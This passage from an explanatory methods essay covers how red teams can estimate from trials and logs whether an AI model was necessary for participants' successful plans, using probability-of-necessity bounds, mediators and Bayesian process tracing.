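In every column, 40 people succeed with the model and 35 would succeed without it, so we can't tell from the trial which column is right.

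Researchers can get a single answer by assuming monotonicity, which here means the model never turns a success into a failure. That leaves only the first column, where the probability of necessity is 0.125. The assumption is risky for a red team because models give wrong answers, as they often did in the cloning task Hong and colleagues studied.

Without monotonicity, even a difference of zero is hard to interpret. *Justifying Models*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences* by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, describes a trial in which half of the treated group and half of the control group succeed. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may help half the people and harm the other half.

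A large difference is more informative. If the success rate with the model is more than double the rate without it, the lower limit is above 0.5, so a successful participant probably needed the model. Courts have applied the same rule to drugs and other exposures, and Tian and Pearl consider it conservative because the true probability may be higher. In the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose about 3.5-fold with models. If the two conditions were otherwise comparable, at least about 70% of the correct answers given with models would have been wrong without them.

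*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to ordered outcomes such as experts' scores. A team could then ask how likely it is that a plan that scored 6 would have scored differently without the model.

### When the model replaces a search that would have worked

The model can supply most of the steps and still make little difference, as the first column shows. Thirty-five of the 40 successful participants would have succeeded without it, mostly by finding the same steps with a search engine. They asked the model because it was quicker or already open.

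The analysts credited the model with 120 of the 160 critical steps in the successful plans. Of those, 105 were in plans by people who would have succeeded without it. The other 15 were in the five plans that needed the model, each for at least one step. So without the model, participants would have missed between 5 and 15 of the 120 steps, or about 4% to 12.5%. The model supplied 75% of the critical steps, but only five of the 40 successful plans would have failed if it had refused to help.

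As in the RAND trial, the internet-only plans can help show whether people would have found the same steps without the model. If the people who succeeded with only the internet took a different approach from those who succeeded with the model, the model may have changed how people planned without changing how many succeeded.

Logs can also narrow the range by showing who used the model. Suppose 50 of the 100 people with access never opened it, and 20 of these non-users and 20 of the users succeeded. The non-users would presumably have done the same without access. Since 35 people would have succeeded without access and 20 of them are non-users, only 15 of the users would have succeeded without the model. At least five of the 20 successful users, or 25%, therefore needed it, which is twice the lower limit for the whole arm.

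Tian and Pearl give an extreme example of the same reasoning, with invented figures for a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 without it, so the lower limit is again 0.125. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who choose the drug die, as do 28 of 1,000 who avoid it. The trial suggests that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The people who avoided it already account for 28 deaths, so we would expect no deaths among those who chose it if they had not taken it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among its users, and the probability of necessity for them is 1.

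### What tracing only successful plans leaves out

If the model spoiled 15 plans, as in the second column, tracing the 40 successful plans would reveal none of them. An analyst might correctly find 20 people who needed the model and expect a difference of 20 successes between the arms. The trial would show a difference of five, because it counts the people the model helped minus the people it harmed:

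people who needed the model − people whose plans it spoiled = difference in successes

*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), similarly warns that process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention.

The equation lets a team check its record against the trial. If graders decide that 30 of the 40 successful participants needed the model, and the true difference between the arms is five successes, then the model must have spoiled 25 plans, which analysts can look for among the 60 failures. If only ten failed plans contain a wrong step from the model, and nothing else suggests that the model did harm, then at most about 15 people needed it. The graders probably underestimated what people could find without it.

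A wrong step from the model doesn't prove that the model made the plan fail, because the participant might have failed anyway. Based on the trial alone, the chance that a person who failed with the model would have succeeded without it could be anywhere from 0 to 58% (35 of 60). The log can provide better evidence, such as a draft in which the participant had the right value before changing it because of the model's answer. A participant can also lose three hours to a bad suggestion and run out of time. The plan would then show no wrong step, so the analyst would have to look at the chats and abandoned drafts.

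### A difference between arms with no step to credit

The reverse can happen too. Suppose 50 people succeed with the model and 35 without it, but every critical step in the 50 successful plans came from a web page. At least 15 of the 50 needed the model, though it supplied none of the content.

The two can differ, for example, when the model steers people away from approaches that cannot work. A participant proposes such an approach, the model points out the problem, and the participant finds another approach online. The analyst starts from the finished plan, which doesn't contain the abandoned approach, so there is no step to trace to the model. An analyst who also listed the approaches each participant gave up would find the model's warning in the chat.

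Saving time can have the same effect. Suppose a session lasts six hours and each of four steps, A to D, takes 100 minutes to find with a search engine. A participant without the model would finish three steps and run out of time on step D. A participant with the model gets step A from it in 20 minutes, finds the other three online, and finishes after 320 minutes. The analyst correctly records that the participant could have found step A without the model, and that step D came from a web page. The step-by-step record makes the model seem unnecessary, but without it the plan would have lacked step D.

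The model may also keep people working. Someone who would have given up after several failed searches may get an encouraging reply and continue for another two hours. Researchers can compare hours worked and dropout rates across the arms, but they can't easily show that a particular reply kept a particular person going.

A third arm could have only the internet but eight hours instead of six. If that arm did as well as people with the model, saved time would plausibly explain the difference.

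### Comparing only the people who reached a step

Researchers who want to know where a model helps may compare how often people pass each step once they reach it. This can give the wrong answer even in a randomised trial:

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the arm | 100 | 100 |
| Reach step C | 60 | 40 |
| Pass step C | 30 | 24 |
| Share of those who reach it who pass | 50% | 60% |
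| Share of everyone who passes | 30% | 24% |

The model seems to make people worse at step C, although more people pass it with the model. This is probably because the model helped 20 extra people reach the step, and they were weaker planners. If 60% of the 40 people who would have reached step C anyway still passed, they account for 24 passes, and the other six came from the 20 extra people, a pass rate of 30%. In that case, the model would have made no difference to anyone's chance of passing step C once they reached it.

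The same figures could also come from a model that gives bad advice on step C. If the model stops nobody from reaching the step, 40 of the 60 would have reached it anyway. Those 40 could have made between 10 and 30 of the 30 passes, so their pass rate with the model is between 25% and 75%. Without the model it was 60%, so the model may have raised or lowered their pass rate.

Random assignment made the two arms alike at the start, but it didn't make the groups who reached step C alike, because the model affected who got there. Counting passes as a share of everyone in each arm makes the comparison fair again, though the result then combines help with step C and help with the steps before it. To measure help with step C alone, researchers can run a replay like the one for step B, with new participants who all start from the same correct work.

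### When do intermediate steps narrow the range?

When a detailed log shows that the model gave a useful answer, the participant understood it and the right step then appeared in the plan, each event makes it look more certain that the participant needed the model. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) calculates how much such evidence can establish.

Under certain conditions, the probability that the model caused the success is the product of the probabilities for the separate links in the chain. Each event must affect only the next one, and the model must have no other route to the outcome. Researchers must also know from experiments how strongly each event affects the next, and no outside factor may influence several events at once.

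For success rates of 40% and 35%, if all the links are equally strong and the log shows that every event went well, the lower limit rises like this:

| Intermediate events observed | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| One | 0.19 |
| Four | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 |

The upper limit stays at 1. Even with a perfect record of an endless chain, the trial's results would still be consistent with only a third of such participants having needed the model.

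Chains with unequal links can be much more informative. Suppose people can get a certain document only from the model, and everyone who gets it succeeds. Each arm has 1,300 people. In the arm with the model, 100 people get the document and succeed, and 420 of the other 1,200 also succeed, for a total of 520, or 40%. In the arm without the model, 455 succeed, or 35%. If the log shows that a participant got the document, the chance that they needed the model is 65%, because 35% of people would have succeeded anyway. No chain that fits these success rates can raise the lower limit above 65%.

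A different chain gives the same trial result but a much lower probability of necessity. Suppose every successful plan needs a certain step, and each arm has 200 people. With the model, all 200 get the step and 80 succeed. Without the model, 175 get the step and 70 succeed. The model was necessary for ten of the 80 successes, so the probability is exactly 12.5%. Finding the step in a participant's log doesn't change that probability, because everyone with the model has the step.

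If the model helps only by providing the document, and a complete log shows that a successful participant never received it, the model didn't cause that success. Dawid and colleagues conclude that intermediate events can rule out a cause, as a failed hoop test does, but generally cannot prove one.

They also consider which event to check when researchers can check only one. In their example, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and the first and last have fallen. Each domino has a 0.995 chance of falling if the one before it fell, and a 0.005 chance otherwise. The lower limit on the probability that the first fall caused the last is 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this limit only to 0.463, because its fall was already almost certain, but learning that the middle domino fell raises it to 0.501. For a long plan with similar links, an analyst may therefore learn more from a draft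 written halfway through than from confirming that the participant read the model's first answer.

A real plan rarely fits a single causal chain, because the model may supply a step and also save time, giving it two routes to the outcome. In such cases, *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) finds that including an intermediate event in the calculation can raise or lower the upper limit on the probability of causation. It recommends calculating the limit with and without that event and taking the smaller value.

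Dawid and colleagues find that knowing whom a cause helps is usually more useful than knowing the steps between cause and effect. Suppose half of each arm has taken a relevant course. Of the 50 people in each arm who took it, 30 succeed with the model and 35 without it. Of the 50 who didn't, 10 succeed with the model and none without it. The totals are still 40 and 35, but all 10 people who succeeded without the course needed the model. At most 15 of the 30 who succeeded with the course needed it, because only 15 of the 50 people who took the course fail without the model. Between 10 and 25 of the 40 successes therefore needed the model, which narrows the range from 12.5–100% to 25–62.5%. Monotonicity is also false here, because the model reduced success among people who took the course.

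A short questionnaire before the study could therefore be more useful than extra monitoring software. The team should still choose the groups before it sees the results.

### Combining the logs and the trial

Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, combine evidence about single cases with comparisons across many cases in one Bayesian model. For a red team, the unknowns would include the shares of people in the four groups from the earlier table: those who succeed either way, only with the AI model, only without it, or never. The analyst starts with a range of beliefs about these shares, and the trial results make some combinations more likely than others. The analyst then uses traces in the logs to help judge which group each person belongs to.

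The model also includes how informative each kind of trace is. Humphreys and Jacobs, in *Supplementary Materials*, give an example that fits failed searches well. Suppose 10% of people who would have succeeded anyway have several failed searches before the model's answer. Nobody knows the rate among people who needed the model, so the analyst treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, for an average of 50%.

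If the analyst starts at even odds that the participant needed the model, seeing the failed searches raises that probability to 83%. It also raises the estimated rate of failed searches among people who needed the model from 50% to about 64%.

If the starting odds come from the trial instead, and monotonicity holds, the probability starts at 0.125 and the same failed searches raise it only to 0.42. An analyst who ignored the trial and started at even odds would have written that this person probably needed the model, when a probability of 0.42 means they probably didn't.

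A trial can also show whether a trace is informative. *Mixing methods*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences*, simulates 2,000 cases and assumes very little about how a cause, an intermediate event and an outcome affect one another. If researchers know that the cause was randomised, they initially put the probability that it produced the outcome in a given case at 0.85. This rises to 0.86 if they observe the intermediate event and falls to 0.53 if they find that it did not happen. If they don't know how the cause was assigned, the probability stays at 0.50 whether or not the intermediate event happened, even though the simulated process is the same.

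Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that the trial leaves open. In another simulation from the chapter, a cause could work through either of two routes. With data on only the cause and the outcome in 1,000 cases, the researchers estimate that it worked through the first route in about 50% of cases. After they observe both routes in just 20 cases, the estimate is 98%. The simulation is unusually simple because the cause always works and always uses the same route. Still, a team that finds clear uplift might learn a good deal about the main route behind it by tracing a few dozen randomly chosen participants.

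### Does the answer depend on the assumed diagram?

To use such a model, the analyst has to draw a diagram of what can affect what. Two analysts with the same trial and logs may draw it differently. One assumes that the AI model can affect a plan only by supplying steps, and concludes that a plan with no steps from the model would have succeeded without it. The other assumes that the model can also help by saving time, and leaves open whether the plan would have succeeded without it.

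*Final Words*, the closing chapter of *Integrated Inferences*, acknowledges that modest changes to a diagram can greatly alter the conclusions. For example, before seeing any data, an analyst who treats all the ways a cause could affect an outcome as equally likely starts with a 0.25 probability that the effect is positive. Adding one intermediate event, and again treating all the possibilities as equally likely, reduces that starting probability to 0.125.

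Diagrams also become complicated quickly. If a step has four possible sources, each either available or not, the step could depend on them in 65,536 ways. Analysts have to rule out most of these by assumption and may not notice everything they have ruled out.

Humphreys and Jacobs accept that one reasonable response is to rely on randomised comparisons wherever possible. They reply that people who explain single cases always make causal assumptions, and that writing these down lets others see which ones matter and test them. They also criticise the common practice of setting a hypothesis's starting probability separately from the probabilities of the traces. Both depend on how the analyst thinks the world works, so they need to be consistent. Bennett, in an endorsement of *Integrated Inferences*, says the book turns this dependence on models into an advantage.

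The reply is a good argument for publishing the diagram, but it doesn't show that the diagram is right. A red team could report the probability of necessity under two or three plausible diagrams. If the probability is 0.2 under one and 0.7 under another, the next experiment should test the assumption on which those two diagrams differ.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The most useful next observation depends on how the record and the trial disagree:

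| Pattern | Possible causes | Observation that would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplied many steps, but the arms did about equally well | People would have found the steps anyway; wrong answers cancelled out the benefit; the trial was too small | Whether internet-only plans contain the same steps; wrong steps from the model in failed plans; the confidence interval for the difference |
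| People with the model did better, but it supplied few steps | It saved time, ruled out dead ends or kept people working; the analysts missed steps that participants reworded or remembered | An internet-only arm with more time; abandoned approaches in the chats; hours worked; graders' accuracy on logs with known sources |
| Graders judge that most successful participants needed the model, but the difference between arms is small | The model spoiled many other plans; graders underestimate what people can find alone | The number of spoiled plans among the failures; a replay without the model, compared with the graders' predictions |
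| Successful plans contain many steps from the model, but people with it did worse overall | Wrong answers or wasted time; in some studies, people with the model had no web search | Failed plans and abandoned drafts; an arm with both the model and web search |
| More people with the model pass a step, but a smaller share of those who reach it pass | The model helped weaker planners reach the step; it gives bad advice on that step | A new trial in which everyone starts at that step with the same correct work |
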